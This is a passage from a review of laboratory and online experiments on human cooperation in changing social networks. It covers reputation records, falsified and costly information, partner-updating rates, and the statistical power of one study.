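Players without records knew how many of their neighbours had cooperated but not which ones, so they could not identify defectors. Since they lost nothing by linking with a defector, they did best to link with as many people as possible, and by the end they had formed about 85% of all possible links. Groups with records formed about 60%, because players cut off defectors and refused their proposals. Northwestern University's *Cooperation, clustering, and assortative mixing in dynamic networks* describes a later experiment in which changing networks sustained cooperation without reputational knowledge. *Reputation is required for cooperation to emerge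 in dynamic networks* (2018) objects that the players in that experiment still had some information about one another.

Players in Madrid judged others by the share of cooperative acts on their record and gave extra weight to the latest act. That weight was almost 30% when they saw three actions and about 16% when they saw five. The order of a person's actions did not matter in the earlier calculation because it assumed constant cooperators and constant defectors, but it matters if people change their behaviour. Most of these participants cooperated no more than two or three times in a row. Weighting the latest act makes opportunistic play riskier, but one defection by a usually cooperative player can then end several relationships. Links lasted only about three rounds on average.

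### Neighbours' records and strangers' records

Edoardo Gallo and Chang Yan varied whose records people could see. They recruited 364 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk and put them in groups of 13, who played for at least 13 rounds and could form or cut links in each one. *A Computational Game-Theoretic Study of Reputation* (Yan, 2014) describes the design. Two linked cooperators earned 3 points each, and two linked defectors lost 3 each. When a defector was linked to a cooperator, the defector earned 5 and the cooperator lost 5. Two players without a link earned nothing from each other, so a defector did better with no link than with a link to another defector.

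Everyone saw the last five actions of their own neighbours. Some groups also saw the last five actions of everybody else, some saw a map of who was linked to whom, and some saw both.

About 30% of all possible pairs were linked and cooperating when players saw only their neighbours' records, compared with 50% to 60% when they saw everyone's. Average earnings also roughly doubled. Part of the difference in pairs arises because the measure rises when players form more links, even if they are no more likely to cooperate. The share of players who cooperated in a given round was also higher when they could see everyone's records, but without the map this difference was too small to rule out chance.

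Players who could see only their neighbours' records had to accept or reject strangers without knowing their past behaviour. A defector who lost one partner could therefore approach another who did not know about the defection, much like the cheats in Fujiwara-Greve and Okuno-Fujiwara's model who defect, leave and start again.

The map made no difference on its own. Combined with everyone's records, it helped cooperators gather in one large community, whose members cut more links and refused more proposals than members of the next largest community. Each interaction in the cooperative community was 23% more beneficial than one in the less cooperative community, according to *Cooperative communities emerge in transparent social networks* (2015), a University of Cambridge summary. In the published article, *The effects of reputational and social knowledge on cooperation*, Gallo and Yan conclude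 that the map changes who cooperates with whom but not the overall level of cooperation.

### When news about third parties changes nothing

More information does not always increase cooperation, particularly when people cannot choose their partners. In *Reputation Effects in Social Networks Do Not Promote Cooperation*, Corten, Rosenkranz and colleagues (2016) had 156 participants at two American universities play in groups of six for 40 rounds. In each round the computer matched every player with two of the other five. The game had a benefit-to-cost ratio of 2, and players could treat their two partners differently. Players in half of the groups saw only the results of their own games, while players in the other half saw every result in their group.

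The experiment tested a model by Raub and Weesie. If everyone sees a defection, all of the defector's partners can retaliate in the next round, and cooperation can be an equilibrium when the continuation probability δ is above c/b, here 1/2. If only the victim knows, they can't retaliate until the pair meets again. Each pair met in 40% of rounds, which raises the threshold to 5/7. News about third parties should therefore make cooperation easier.

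Groups with full information cooperated slightly less than the others at one university and slightly more at the other, and both differences could easily be due to chance. The model predicts that full information increases cooperation when two players first meet, because each has more to lose from a bad reputation, but cooperation in first meetings was slightly lower at both universities.

One explanation is the length of the game. A game of random length that lasted 40 rounds on average would have a δ of 0.975, far above both thresholds, 1/2 and 5/7. Cooperation was therefore sustainable with or without the news, and the experiment did not test values of δ between the thresholds, where news should matter most.

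Corten and colleagues suggest that news can also do harm. If people stop cooperating with anyone they see defect, a single mistake costs a player one partner when only the victim sees it, but all five when everyone does. News would then make some groups very cooperative and others very uncooperative, without raising the average. Groups with full information did differ more from one another at the second university, but at the first the difference could be due to chance.

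Complexity may also have played a part. Rapoport and colleagues had earlier found about 19 percentage points more cooperation when players knew what their partners had done to others, though they reported no significance tests. Their players had one partner per round instead of two and saw less information about other people's games. Corten and colleagues calculated that a few groups would be enough to detect an effect that large, assuming that groups varied by about 10 points. Late in the game, groups at the first university varied by 13 to 19 points, so Corten and colleagues could have missed a smaller benefit.

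Players in this experiment who learned that a partner had defected on others could not avoid that partner. They could only defect in response, which invited retaliation.

### Paying to check a new partner

*Know Thy Neighbor* (Antonioni, Cacault and colleagues, 2014) varied the price of information about potential partners. Students in Lausanne played in groups of 20. For each link, cooperating cost a player 10 points and gave the other player 20. After choosing an action for the round, each player could cut one link or ask for a new partner, whom the computer picked at random. Before accepting a new link, a player could look up the action the other person had already chosen for that round. This was free for some groups and cost 4 or 8 points for others.

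| Price of looking | Cooperation in the last five rounds | Cooperators who looked | Average neighbours at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 75% | 95% | About 6 |
| 4 | 57% | Just under 80% | About 5 |
| 8 | 38% | About 60% | Fewer than 4 |

Cooperation started just below 50% at all three prices. It rose steadily when looking was free, less at a price of 4 and not at all at a price of 8.

A cooperator who accepts a defector loses 10 points in that round and can cut the link in the next. If half of all potential partners are defectors, checking a partner's reputation first saves 5 points on average, so it is worth paying 4 points but not 8 unless defectors are more common. Defectors have no such reason to check, since they lose nothing by linking to another defector and gain 20 points from a cooperator. They almost stopped checking when it cost anything.

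Awaya objected on theoretical grounds that an indifferent player will never pay for information. Cooperators here were not indifferent, and most did pay. But they probably still checked less than would have been best for the group, because only the person who checks pays for it, while everyone benefits. Each check discourages defection by making defectors more likely to be turned away.

The average at a price of 4 combines two different outcomes. Some groups ended up with a large majority of cooperators, as when information was free, and others with many defectors and a few poorly connected cooperators. This resembles the coordination game that appears in theory when links change faster than strategies. The experiment had only six groups across the three prices, so one group reaching the other outcome could change an average considerably.

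### Buying a better record

In the 2016 experiment, Antonioni and colleagues let players falsify their own records. The 140 participants, again students in Lausanne, played in groups of 20 with the same payoffs as in Madrid, so a cooperator lost nothing to a defecting neighbour. Games lasted 30 rounds, though players knew only that there would be between 20 and 50.

Each player had a cooperation index, the number of times they had cooperated in the last five rounds. Everyone started at 3. Players saw the indices of their neighbours and potential partners, but not the order of those people's past actions, and they could not recognise a neighbour from one round to the next. In each round they could cut a link, propose one to a random stranger, and accept or refuse proposals.

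In four of the seven groups, players could also pay to change the index that others saw. Each point of change cost 4 points of earnings and lasted for one round, so someone who had cooperated twice in five rounds could pay 8 points to show a 4. Everybody knew this was possible, but nobody could tell whether a particular index was genuine.

The price made faking expensive compared with cooperating. Cooperating costs a player 3 points for each cooperating neighbour and raises the index by one for five rounds, while buying the same increase costs 20 points. Cooperating is therefore cheaper than faking for anyone with fewer than seven cooperating neighbours. In a trial session with a price of 9 points, the same calculation gives 15 neighbours, and very few players faked anything.

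Total cooperation was about the same whether or not players could fake their indices, starting at about 60% and ending at about 50%. Players also cut links roughly 20% of the time in both kinds of group. But when indices could be false, they were more wary of strangers and accepted fewer new links.

Antonioni and colleagues call the roughly 60% of players who bought less than half an index point per round "reliable" and the rest "cheaters". Most cheaters bought between half a point and two points per round, usually to display an index of about 3 when their true index was 0 or 1. An index of 3 was high enough to keep their neighbours and attract new ones. The dividing line is somewhat arbitrary, but reliable players cooperated considerably more than cheaters. The distributions of the indices that the two groups displayed were still statistically indistinguishable, so players could learn almost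 nothing from a displayed index about whether the person behind it was a cheater.

Cheaters earned more than reliable players even after paying for their fake points. Cheaters earned close to the average in the groups with genuine records, while reliable players earned less than that average because they kept cooperating with neighbours who often gave nothing back. The Gini coefficient of final earnings, which is 0 when everyone earns the same and 1 when one person earns everything, was 0.37 with fake records and 0.27 without.

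Cheaters came out ahead even though earning a good record usually took fewer points than buying one. One likely reason is that many reliable players cooperated more than they needed to. A player who always cooperated gave up 3 points per cooperating neighbour each round, although an index of 3 was enough to avoid most link cutting.

The finding that total cooperation did not change is less certain than the split between players, because only seven groups took part and a moderate fall might not show up. Total earnings were lower when players could fake their records, but the difference is statistically significant only if each group's two games count as separate observations. Lozano, Antonioni and colleagues later based a simulation on this experiment in *Cooperation on dynamic networks within an uncertain reputation environment* (2018).

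### Which kinds of doubt do the most harm

The experiments in which players could choose their partners differ in what players lacked and in how much a bad partner could cost them.

| What changed | Points a cooperator gets from a cooperator | Points a cooperator gets from a defector | Cooperation with good information | Cooperation with poorer information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No past actions instead of three or five | 7 | 0 | About 60% | Falls to 20% |
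| Only neighbours' records instead of everyone's | 3 | −5 | 50–60% of possible pairs | About 30% of possible pairs |
| Paying 8 points to check a new partner | 10 | −10 | 75% | 38% |
| Players can buy a better record | 7 | 0 | About 50% | About 50% |

Missing and costly information reduced cooperation substantially, while falsified information mainly moved earnings from honest players to cheaters. The experiments on missing and falsified records used the same payoffs, so payoffs cannot explain this difference, but the price of faking probably can. Players had to cooperate or pay to get a good record, so defectors who didn't pay risked losing partners. If faking were free, every defector could show a perfect record, and players would know no more about each other than the groups in Madrid that saw no past actions. Antonioni and colleagues decided against free faking because it would have made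 reputation almost useless.

The payoffs may still have softened the effects of fraud, because a cooperator who trusted a false index neither gained nor lost points from that link. In the games where a cooperator loses 5 or 10 points to a defector, cooperators might respond to fraud by refusing strangers or by defecting. The finding that fraud left the level of cooperation unchanged may therefore not apply where a bad partner causes losses.

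Chance errors can also make honest people look bad, unlike the fraud in Lausanne, where players could only improve their own records. Gallo and colleagues found that reputational uncertainty significantly lowered cooperation in networks, although Dreber and colleagues had found that a low error rate did little harm to cooperation in pairs.

The effect on inequality is also uncertain outside this experiment. *The effects of reputation on inequality in network cooperation games* describes an earlier analysis of nine network experiments, in which showing people's reputations raised earnings inequality in some, lowered it in others and sometimes hardly changed it.

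Lies about other people resemble both fraud and error, since a false accusation can make an honest person lose partners just as a chance error can. People have some defences against such lies that the players in Lausanne lacked, because those players had only a single number to go on. Takács and colleagues cite work by Hess and Hagen, who found that people believe gossip more when it comes from several independent sources and consider how the person spreading it is related to its target.

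## Experiments on how often people can change partners

The simplest way to vary the pace of change is to let some people keep one partner for a whole game and give others a new one every round. Duffy and Ochs (2008), in *Cooperative Behavior and the Frequency of Social Interaction*, did this in an experiment with 344 students at the University of Pittsburgh. The students played a prisoner's dilemma with a b/c of 2, and each game continued after every round with probability 0.9. In some sessions the computer kept each pair together for the whole game, and in others it formed new pairs at random after every round. Nobody could choose a partner. In groups of 14, people cooperated this often:

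| | Same partner for the whole game | New random partner every round |
|---|---|---|
| First round of the first game | 48.2% | 42.9% |
| First half of the session | 46.2% | 10.5% |
| Second half of the session | 63.4% | 4.5% |

People cooperated at similar rates at first and learned to behave differently. Groups of six showed the same contrast. When Duffy and Ochs switched a group from fixed to random partners halfway through a session, cooperation immediately collapsed, and when they did the reverse, it immediately rose.

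These anonymous strangers could in theory have cooperated. In 1992 Michihiro Kandori showed that a group can deter defection through contagion, in which anyone who meets a defector defects from then on. The number of defectors can then double every round, and in a group of 14, one defection would usually reach everybody in about six rounds. By Duffy and Ochs's calculations, this threat could support full cooperation in groups of up to 30 people. But it requires people who have been cheated to defect on strangers who did nothing wrong, and the students did not sustain cooperation this way.

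Many students were willing to cooperate if enough others did. In three further sessions, Duffy and Ochs asked each student how many of the other 13 would have to cooperate before they would too. Between 50% and 79% of each group gave a number, on average 8, and almost all the others said they would never cooperate. Only 26% then cooperated in a single game, too few to satisfy most of those who had given a number. In the repeated games with random partners that followed, cooperation averaged 4%.

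Showing students their new partner's last action did not clearly increase cooperation, which stayed below 20% on average. This fits Clark and colleagues' result that records of a person's own actions cannot support a strict equilibrium with cooperation in the donation game. The students also had no way to avoid a partner with a bad record.

Keeping the same partners matters less when each player has several neighbours and must choose one action for all of them. In *Consistent Strategy Updating in Spatial and Non-Spatial Behavioral Experiments*, Grujić, Röhl and colleagues (2012) analysed the choices of 400 people who played on small square grids. Neighbours stayed the same in 15 groups and changed after every round in the other 10. Cooperation was no higher with fixed neighbours.

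### Random chances to change a link

*Dynamic Social Networks Promote Cooperation in Experiments with Humans* (Rand, Arbesman and Christakis, 2011) reports experiments in which players could choose whether to keep a neighbour. Nearly 800 people recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk played in groups averaging 20. The computer linked 20% of all pairs at random at the start. A cooperator paid 50 points per neighbour to give each neighbour 100, so b/c was again 2. Each game continued with probability 0.8 after every round, so it lasted five rounds on average.

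The experiment had four conditions. In one the network never changed, and in another the computer reshuffled it after every round. In the other two, the computer drew 10% or 30% of all pairs after each round and picked one member of each pair at random. That person learned what the other had just done, and could then cut the link between them, or create one if there was none, without the other's consent.

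Cooperation fell over time in the fixed network, in the reshuffled network, and at the 10% updating rate. At the 30% rate, cooperation remained stable, and in later rounds it was significantly higher than in the fixed network or at the 10% rate. Players tended to cut links with defectors and form links with cooperators, which gave everyone a reason to cooperate.

A group of 20 has 190 pairs, so when 10% of pairs could be changed each round, there were 19 decisions per round, about one per player. But players could not choose which of their links they decided on. A cooperator with a defecting neighbour had only a 5% chance per round of being able to cut that link, so the average wait would be 20 rounds, while the game usually lasted five. At 30%, the average wait was still almost seven rounds.

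The prospect of gaining new links was probably a stronger incentive to cooperate than the fear of losing old ones. A player with three neighbours in a group of 20 has 16 potential new neighbours. At the 30% rate, other players get on average fewer than 0.5 chances per round to cut a link with that player, but 2.4 chances to create one. A player who cooperates can therefore expect to gain links faster than a defector loses them.

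Losing links may also have changed people's behaviour. The Harvard Gazette's *Nice guys can finish first* (2011) reports that players who defected at first were twice as likely to start cooperating after others shunned them. But the experimenters did not assign shunning at random, so the shunned players may have differed from the rest in other ways.

### Choosing which partner to change

Since a 10% rate failed and a 30% rate worked, updating may help only above some threshold. Wang, Suri and Watts (2012) tested this in *Cooperation and assortativity with dynamic partner updating*, using a much wider range of rates and letting players choose whose links to change. Groups of 24 played for 12 rounds. Each player started with five neighbours, either in four separate cliques of six or in a random network. Everyone could see the last five actions of all players.

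After every r rounds, each player could make up to k changes. Players could cut a link without the other person's consent or propose one, which formed only if the other person accepted. Rejected proposals counted toward the k changes. Two cooperators earned 4 points each from their link, and two defectors earned 1 each. When a defector was linked to a cooperator, the defector earned 7 and the cooperator lost 1.

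| Players could change partners | Total changes allowed per player (k = 1, 3 or 5) | Cooperation compared with a fixed network |
|---|---|---|
| After every round | 11, 33 or 55 | Significantly higher from both starting networks |
| After every 3 rounds | 3, 9 or 15 | Significantly higher from both starting networks |
| After every 6 rounds | 1, 3 or 5 | Significantly higher only with 3 or 5 changes and a random starting network |

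In the first two rows, between 80% and 100% of players cooperated until the end approached. Even one change every three rounds had a large effect, although it affected at most 3% of pairs per round. More frequent changes increased cooperation further, but by smaller and smaller amounts. Wang and colleagues found no threshold. Their players could deal with a particular neighbour as soon as they were allowed a change, while players in the 2011 experiment had to wait for the computer to draw the right pair. A low updating rate therefore protects cooperators much less if chance decides which links they can change.

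However, players rarely used their changes to punish defectors, and only 10% of changes cut a link. When players could change partners after every round, cooperators accepted about 40% of the links that defectors proposed. The payoffs explain this, because a cooperator with one change to make gains 4 points a round by adding another cooperator but saves only 1 by dropping a defector. Defectors lost few partners, cooperators eventually started defecting in response, and cooperation collapsed in the last few rounds.

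The researchers then ran 12 more games in which a cooperator lost 5 points to a defector and two defectors lost 1 each. This made dropping a defector worth more than adding a cooperator. Cuts rose to 22% of partner changes, and cooperation was higher and lasted longer than before at every updating rate above zero. In seven of the nine games with updating, more than 90% of players cooperated in nine of the 12 rounds. Letting players make 23 changes per round, enough to reconsider every other player, produced no noticeable improvement over five.

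In this study, the same 108 people filled all the places in 94 games of 24 players, so each person played about 21 games on average. Wang and colleagues allowed for experience and differences between people in their statistical model, but their participants may have learned to cooperate better than newcomers would.

### A peak at intermediate rates

Both of these experiments found that more frequent updating helps, or at least does no harm. Shirado, Fu and colleagues (2013), in *Quality versus quantity of social ties in experimental cooperative networks*, tested updating rates of 0, 5, 10, 30, 50, 70, 80, 90 and 100% and found that cooperation held up best at 70%. They recruited 1,529 people through Mechanical Turk, none of whom played twice, and formed 90 networks, ten for each rate, with an average of 17 players.

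The payoffs, starting density of links and way of updating were the same as in the 2011 experiment. Games lasted 15 rounds, but players knew neither the number of rounds nor the updating rate. About 65% of players cooperated in the first round at every rate. Cooperation then visibly declined at 0%, 30% and 100%, but stayed fairly steady at 70%.

The result at 30% differs from that of Rand and colleagues, who had found stable cooperation at the same rate with almost the same design. Their games were shorter, averaging five rounds, so a slow decline had less time to show. Players may also have behaved differently because they expected games of a different length. Shirado and colleagues put more weight on the overall shape of the curve than on the exact position of its peak, which is reasonable with only ten networks per rate. In a later experiment that also varied reputational uncertainty,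 Gallo and colleagues found only a weak effect of pace.

At every rate above zero, the network grew until 60% to 70% of all possible links existed. This took nine rounds at a rate of 10% but only one at 90% or 100%. While links were scarce, people accepted defectors because they wanted as many neighbours as possible. Once they had enough neighbours, they refused more new links with defectors and cut more existing ones.

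Slow updating kept players in the first phase for longer. At 30%, links between cooperators and defectors formed more often than they broke, so cooperators were linked to more and more defectors. Between 70% and 90%, such links broke more often than they formed. At 100%, cooperators again could not cut these links fast enough. They had linked to many defectors in the opening rounds, and although they quickly cut many of those links, defectors kept reconnecting with them. Some cooperators gave up and defected.

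A small change in the mix of neighbours can determine whether cooperation grows or declines. Shirado and colleagues estimated that a typical cooperator became more likely than not to switch to defection when fewer than 42% of their neighbours cooperated, while a typical defector became more likely than not to switch to cooperation only when more than 86% did. If 65% of everyone's neighbours cooperate, as in the first round, their estimates imply that about 16% of all players switch to defection in the next round and 13% to cooperation, so cooperation declines. If cooperators raise the share among their own neighbours to 75%, while the share among defectors' neighbours stays at 65%, only 11% switch to defection and cooperation grows.

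Some players defected throughout, no matter how many links they lost. Shirado and colleagues suggest that the results might have been different if players could have distinguished these permanent defectors from people who were only retaliating. Players saw just one past action when they decided on a link, which was not enough to tell the two apart.

In 2015, Akihiro Nishi, Shirado and Nicholas Christakis used the same games to study wealth and found that intermediate updating rates increased total wealth and reduced inequality. Part of the gain in wealth follows from the payoffs, because each cooperative act creates 50 points per neighbour.

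### Why a cut link comes back

Defectors could keep relinking to cooperators because they did not need the cooperators' consent. Suppose cooperators always cut links with defectors and never create them, while defectors link to cooperators whenever they can. When the computer draws a cooperator and a defector, each has a 50% chance of being the one who decides, so an existing link is cut half the time and a missing link is created half the time. The share of such pairs that are linked therefore settles at one half, however high the updating rate is.

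If both people must agree to a new link, a cooperator who has cut off a defector can refuse to link with them again. The next table gives the share of cooperator–defector pairs that would be linked after five rounds under each rule, if 20% are linked at the start and nobody changes strategy.

| Updating rate | One person can create a link | Both must agree to a link |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 32% | 15% |
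| 30% | 45% | 9% |
| 70% | 50% | 2% |
| 100% | 50% | 0.6% |

Faster updating always helps these cooperators get rid of defectors when links require mutual consent, but when links are one-sided it only brings defectors to them sooner. This calculation explains why a high updating rate need not protect cooperators. It assumes that players are equally choosy throughout, however, so it doesn't explain why 70% did better than 100%. That difference depends on how many defectors cooperators accept in the opening rounds and how many chances they later have to drop them.

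Shirado and colleagues thought their results would probably have differed under mutual consent, contrasting them with the steady rise in cooperation that Wang and colleagues found. They chose the one-sided rule because most of the theories they were testing assume it, and because waiting for both people to answer every proposal slows down an online game and makes people drop out. But the two experiments also differed in their payoffs, how many past actions players saw, whether players could choose whom to approach, and how often the same people took part. Consent is therefore a plausible but not established explanation for the different results. Mutual consent is closer to ordinary friendship and trade, where nobody can start a relationship alone, while one-sided links are closer to sending someone unwanted messages.

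### Which behaviour spreads

Changing partners also affects how people influence each other. Jordan, Rand and colleagues (2013), in *Contagion of Cooperation in Static and Fluid Social Networks*, reanalysed the 2011 experiment to see how players responded to what their neighbours had just done. Defection spread at every updating rate. With the fixed network and both updating rates combined, the odds that a cooperator would switch to defection were about 15 times as high when all their neighbours defected as when all cooperated. The odds that a defector would switch to cooperation were only about 3.5 times as high when all their neighbours cooperated as when none did.

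In the fixed network and at the 10% rate, defectors were more likely to start cooperating if their neighbours cooperated. At 30%, this was not true in the first four rounds, when many defectors switched to cooperation whatever their neighbours did. It became true from the fifth round on, when new links had become rare. Players who had just gained new neighbours were also less influenced by what their neighbours did. Jordan and colleagues infer that people cooperated early to attract new partners, so the partners they already had mattered less to them.

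The same reasoning should have stopped cooperators from switching to defection, but it did not. Cooperators who met defectors would often have done better to keep cooperating, attract other cooperators and cut their links to defectors when they could. Jordan and colleagues suggest that people want to retaliate against unfair treatment even when it leaves them worse off, and that retaliating at once is more satisfying than waiting for a chance to leave. This fits the 2011 design, in which people had to wait a long time for that chance.

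### When a fixed network is enough

Some networks sustain cooperation even when no one can change partners. Rand, Nowak and colleagues (2014) tested the theoretical condition for this, that b/c must exceed each player's number of neighbours, in *Static network structure can stabilize human cooperation*. They arranged players in a ring and linked each one to the nearest players on either side.

In the first experiment, 109 Yale students, each with two neighbours on a ring, played for 50 rounds with a benefit-to-cost ratio of 6. In some sessions their positions stayed the same, and in others the researchers reshuffled them every round. Cooperation stayed high when positions were fixed but declined when they were reshuffled.

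In the second experiment, 1,163 people recruited online played for 15 rounds, with two, four or six neighbours and a b/c of 2, 4 or 6. In the three combinations where b/c exceeded the number of neighbours, cooperation levelled off in the second half of the game. In the other six, it kept falling. Last-round cooperation was no higher when b/c equalled the number of neighbours than when b/c was lower. When players were reshuffled every round, cooperation fell even in the three combinations where b/c exceeded the number of neighbours, so a high return on cooperating alone did not explain the result.

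The fixed rings sustained cooperation because cooperators ended up next to other cooperators. Defectors earned significantly more than cooperators where b/c was too low, but not where it was high enough. Players in this experiment could see their neighbours' earnings, and the theory assumes that people copy successful neighbours.

This helps explain why so many experiments on fixed networks failed. The 2011 experiment had a b/c of 2 and about 3.25 neighbours per player at the start. Wang and colleagues' original payoffs give a b/c of 2.2, but their players began with five neighbours. In Shirado and colleagues' networks, b/c was 2 and players ended up with about ten neighbours each. That b/c is far below what a fixed network would need, yet cooperation held up at a 70% updating rate. Choosing partners can therefore sustain cooperation at much lower returns than a fixed network can. However,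 fixed networks matched changing ones under some conditions in a later experiment with 2,675 people, according to the abstract that MindBlog (2018) reprints.

### The threat of leaving

The option to change partners may support cooperation even when people rarely use it. In a 2014 study, Peter Bednarik, Katrin Fehl and Dirk Semmann made players pay to build new links. Players became much less likely to break off relationships, and when the cost was high, the network hardly changed. Yet cooperation was no lower than when new links were free. The researchers concluded that people cooperated mainly because their partners could leave them, and that cooperators grouping together played only a minor role.

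People in this experiment had the same opportunities to leave but used them at different rates, whereas Rand et al., Wang et al. and Shirado et al. varied the opportunities. A low number of break-ups therefore does not necessarily mean that people are unable to leave.

The threat can also protect relationships that people cannot end. In a 2018 study, Ashley Harrell, David Melamed and Brent Simpson examined networks with both changeable and permanent links. Having some changeable links raised cooperation even between people whose own link was permanent, because cooperation spilled over from the changeable links. This is encouraging for settings such as workplaces and families, where people can replace some of their contacts but not all.

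Relationships differ in strength as well as in how easily they end. In 2019 Edoardo Gallo, Yohanes Riyanto, Tat-How Teh and Nilanjan Roy reported an experiment in which strong links helped a cooperative elite emerge. A well-connected group may cooperate closely while others remain outside it, and an average level of cooperation can hide this division.

Moving away from bad neighbours is less effective at sustaining cooperation than cutting links with them. In *Short-Range Mobility and the Evolution of Cooperation* (Antonioni, Tomassini and Sánchez, 2015), people played a prisoner's dilemma with their neighbours on a partly empty grid and could move around it. Being able to move had no noticeable effect on cooperation. Cooperators formed clusters, but these broke up within a few rounds because people at the edges stopped tolerating defectors who exploited them. A player who moves changes several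 neighbours at once and cannot stop a defector from following. Similarly, in networks where one person can create a link alone, a cooperator cannot refuse a defector who links to them again.

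## Experiments that vary reputation and the pace of change together

Players in most experiments on updating rates see accurate records, and players in most experiments on errors cannot change partners. Gallo and colleagues combined the two factors to find out whether people can still choose good partners when records are unreliable. Their participants, 384 undergraduates at Nanyang Technological University in Singapore, played in groups of 12, with eight groups in each of four conditions.

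In half of the groups, every action came out as the player intended. In the other half, the computer reversed each action with 15% probability. As in Dreber and colleagues' sessions, players knew this probability but learned only of their own reversals.

The groups also differed in how quickly links could change. Before each round, the computer randomly drew 6 of the group's 66 pairs (9%) in the slow groups and 33 (50%) in the fast groups. If a drawn pair was linked, either member could cut the link. If not, either could propose one, which formed only if the other agreed. Everyone began with links to all 11 others and could see the last five actions of everybody in the group. Each player chose a single action for all neighbours. The game lasted at least 25 rounds, and each round after that had a 50% chance of being the last.

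The payoffs were those of Gallo and Yan's experiment. Two linked cooperators earned 3 points each, two linked defectors lost 3 each, and when a defector was linked to a cooperator, the defector earned 5 and the cooperator lost 5. This is the donation game where b = 8 and c = 2, with 3 points subtracted for each link. The b/c ratio of 4 equals the highest in Dreber and colleagues' experiment on pairs, but here a link to a defector is worse than no link. A cooperator gains from a link only if the neighbour cooperates more than 62.5% of the time, while the threshold for a defector is 37.5%.

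### Cooperation and earnings in the four conditions

Gallo and colleagues measured cooperation as the share of the 66 possible pairs who were linked and both meant to cooperate. The table gives averages for rounds 2 to 21 because cooperation dropped steeply as the end approached. The first three rows are published figures, and the others are approximations calculated from published averages.

| | Slow, no errors | Slow, errors | Fast, no errors | Fast, errors |
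|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mutually cooperating pairs, as a share of 66 | 0.255 | 0.144 | 0.285 | 0.198 |
| Points earned by the whole group per round | 56 | −20 | 96 | 21 |
| Average neighbours per player | 7.5 | 7.3 | 6.2 | 6.7 |
| Share of individual choices that were meant to be cooperative | 60% | 44% | 68% | 56% |
| Links where both meant to cooperate | 17 | 10 | 19 | 13 |
| Links where one meant to cooperate | 21 | 20 | 16 | 19 |
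| Links where both meant to defect | 7 | 14 | 3 | 8 |

The first row is lower than the cooperation rates in other experiments because it counts pairs rather than choices. If 70% of players cooperate and two thirds of pairs have a link, only about a third of all pairs are linked with both players cooperating. The fourth row gives the rate that is comparable with other studies. Compared with the first round, when about 56% of players cooperated in every condition, cooperation without errors rose a little in the slow groups and more in the fast ones. With errors, it fell in the slow groups and stayed level in the fast ones.

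The next table shows the effect of each factor while the other stays the same. The p-value is the chance of seeing a difference at least this large if the factor had no effect.

| Change | Effect on cooperating pairs | p-value | Effect on group points | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adding errors, slow groups | −0.111 | 0.003 | −77 | 0.017 |
| Adding errors, fast groups | −0.087 | 0.024 | −75 | 0.028 |
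| Faster updating, no errors | +0.030 | 0.345 | +40 | 0.182 |
| Faster updating, errors | +0.054 | 0.071 | +41 | 0.132 |

Gallo and colleagues conclude that reputational uncertainty has a first-order effect on cooperation and the pace of change at best a second-order one. Errors lowered the share of individual choices that were cooperative by about 16 percentage points in slow groups and 12 in fast ones. In Dreber and colleagues' pairs, with the same b/c and a slightly lower error rate, cooperation fell by 19 points. The chance to choose partners therefore did not obviously protect people from errors, although the two experiments differ in too many ways for a precise comparison.

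Reversals shrink every expected payoff in this game by 30%, so two players who mean to cooperate average 2.1 points each instead of 3. If nobody had changed their behaviour, reversals would have lowered a group's total by about 17 points a round at the slow rate and 29 at the fast rate. The actual losses were about 75 points, so most of the loss came from how players responded to the reversals.

Faster updating worked mainly by removing links that involved a defector. Without errors, links between two defectors fell from 7 to 3 and mixed links from 21 to 16, while links between two cooperators rose only from 17 to 19. The main measure includes only cooperating pairs, so it leaves out most of this improvement. The share of existing links that joined two cooperators rose from 37% to 51% without errors and from 22% to 32% with them. Groups earned about 40 more points a round with faster updating,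 roughly half of what they lost because of errors.

### What eight groups per condition can show

How likely this gain is to be due to chance depends on how much the groups differed from one another. After each average, Gallo and colleagues give in brackets what they call a standard error, which measures how far an average is likely to be from the true value. For cooperation, the numbers are 0.063 without errors and 0.052 with errors in the slow groups, and 0.080 and 0.073 in the fast groups.

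These numbers make sense as standard deviations, which measure how much individual groups or links differ, but they cannot be standard errors. If they were, the fall of 0.111 in the slow groups would be only 1.4 times its standard error, and the test could not have given a p-value of 0.003. The article also reports that the 1,972 links that existed from the start lasted 11.56 rounds on average, with 8.23 in brackets. If 8.23 were a standard error, the standard deviation of these durations would be about 365 rounds, in a game that lasted little more than 25.

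On that reading, a standard t-test had an 80% chance of detecting the effect of faster updating only if faster updating raised cooperation by about 0.11 without errors, or 0.10 with them. The observed gains were 0.03 and 0.05. If those are the true effects, the experiment had about a one in eight chance of finding a significant result without errors, and a little over one in three with them. To have an 80% chance, it would have needed about 90 groups per condition without errors and 23 with them.

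The results are compatible with a substantial effect of pace. The 95% confidence interval for the gain from faster updating runs from about −0.05 to 0.11 without errors and from −0.01 to 0.12 with them. The average gain across the two comparisons is 0.042 (p ≈ 0.09).

The experiment also leaves some doubt about whether errors matter more than pace. On average, errors lowered cooperation by 0.099 and faster updating raised it by 0.042, a difference in size of 0.057. This equals the combined effect of both changes, which is the gap between the slow groups without errors (0.255) and the fast groups with errors (0.198). A t-test on those two conditions gives a p-value of about 0.12.

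Gallo and colleagues write that they could not replicate the strong effect of updating found by Rand and colleagues and by Wang and colleagues. A fairer reading is that their experiment was too small to confirm or rule out a moderate effect.

### Keeping and inviting players with poor records

Gallo and colleagues recorded every decision about a link, so they could study how errors changed the use of network punishment. They call a player lenient if the player keeps a link to a neighbour who cooperated at most once in the last five rounds, and forgiving if the player proposes a link to someone with such a record. Dreber and colleagues had measured retaliation between two people, and these definitions extend that work to networks.

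When they had the chance, players cut only about 2% of their links to neighbours who had cooperated four or five times. They proposed links to about 90% of unconnected players with such records, but generally to fewer than 58% of those with worse ones. Errors made them more willing to keep or invite people with poor records. The next table shows by how much errors multiplied the odds of each decision, after adjusting for the player's own last action, position in the network and background.

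| Decision | Other player's cooperative acts in five | Slow groups | Fast groups | p-value for the difference between slow and fast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cutting a link | 0 or 1 | 0.67 | 0.39 | 0.31 |
| Cutting a link | 2 or 3 | 0.69 | 0.44 | 0.24 |
| Proposing a link | 0 or 1 | 5.4 | 2.2 | 0.62 |
| Proposing a link | 2 or 3 | 1.2 | 2.1 | 0.12 |

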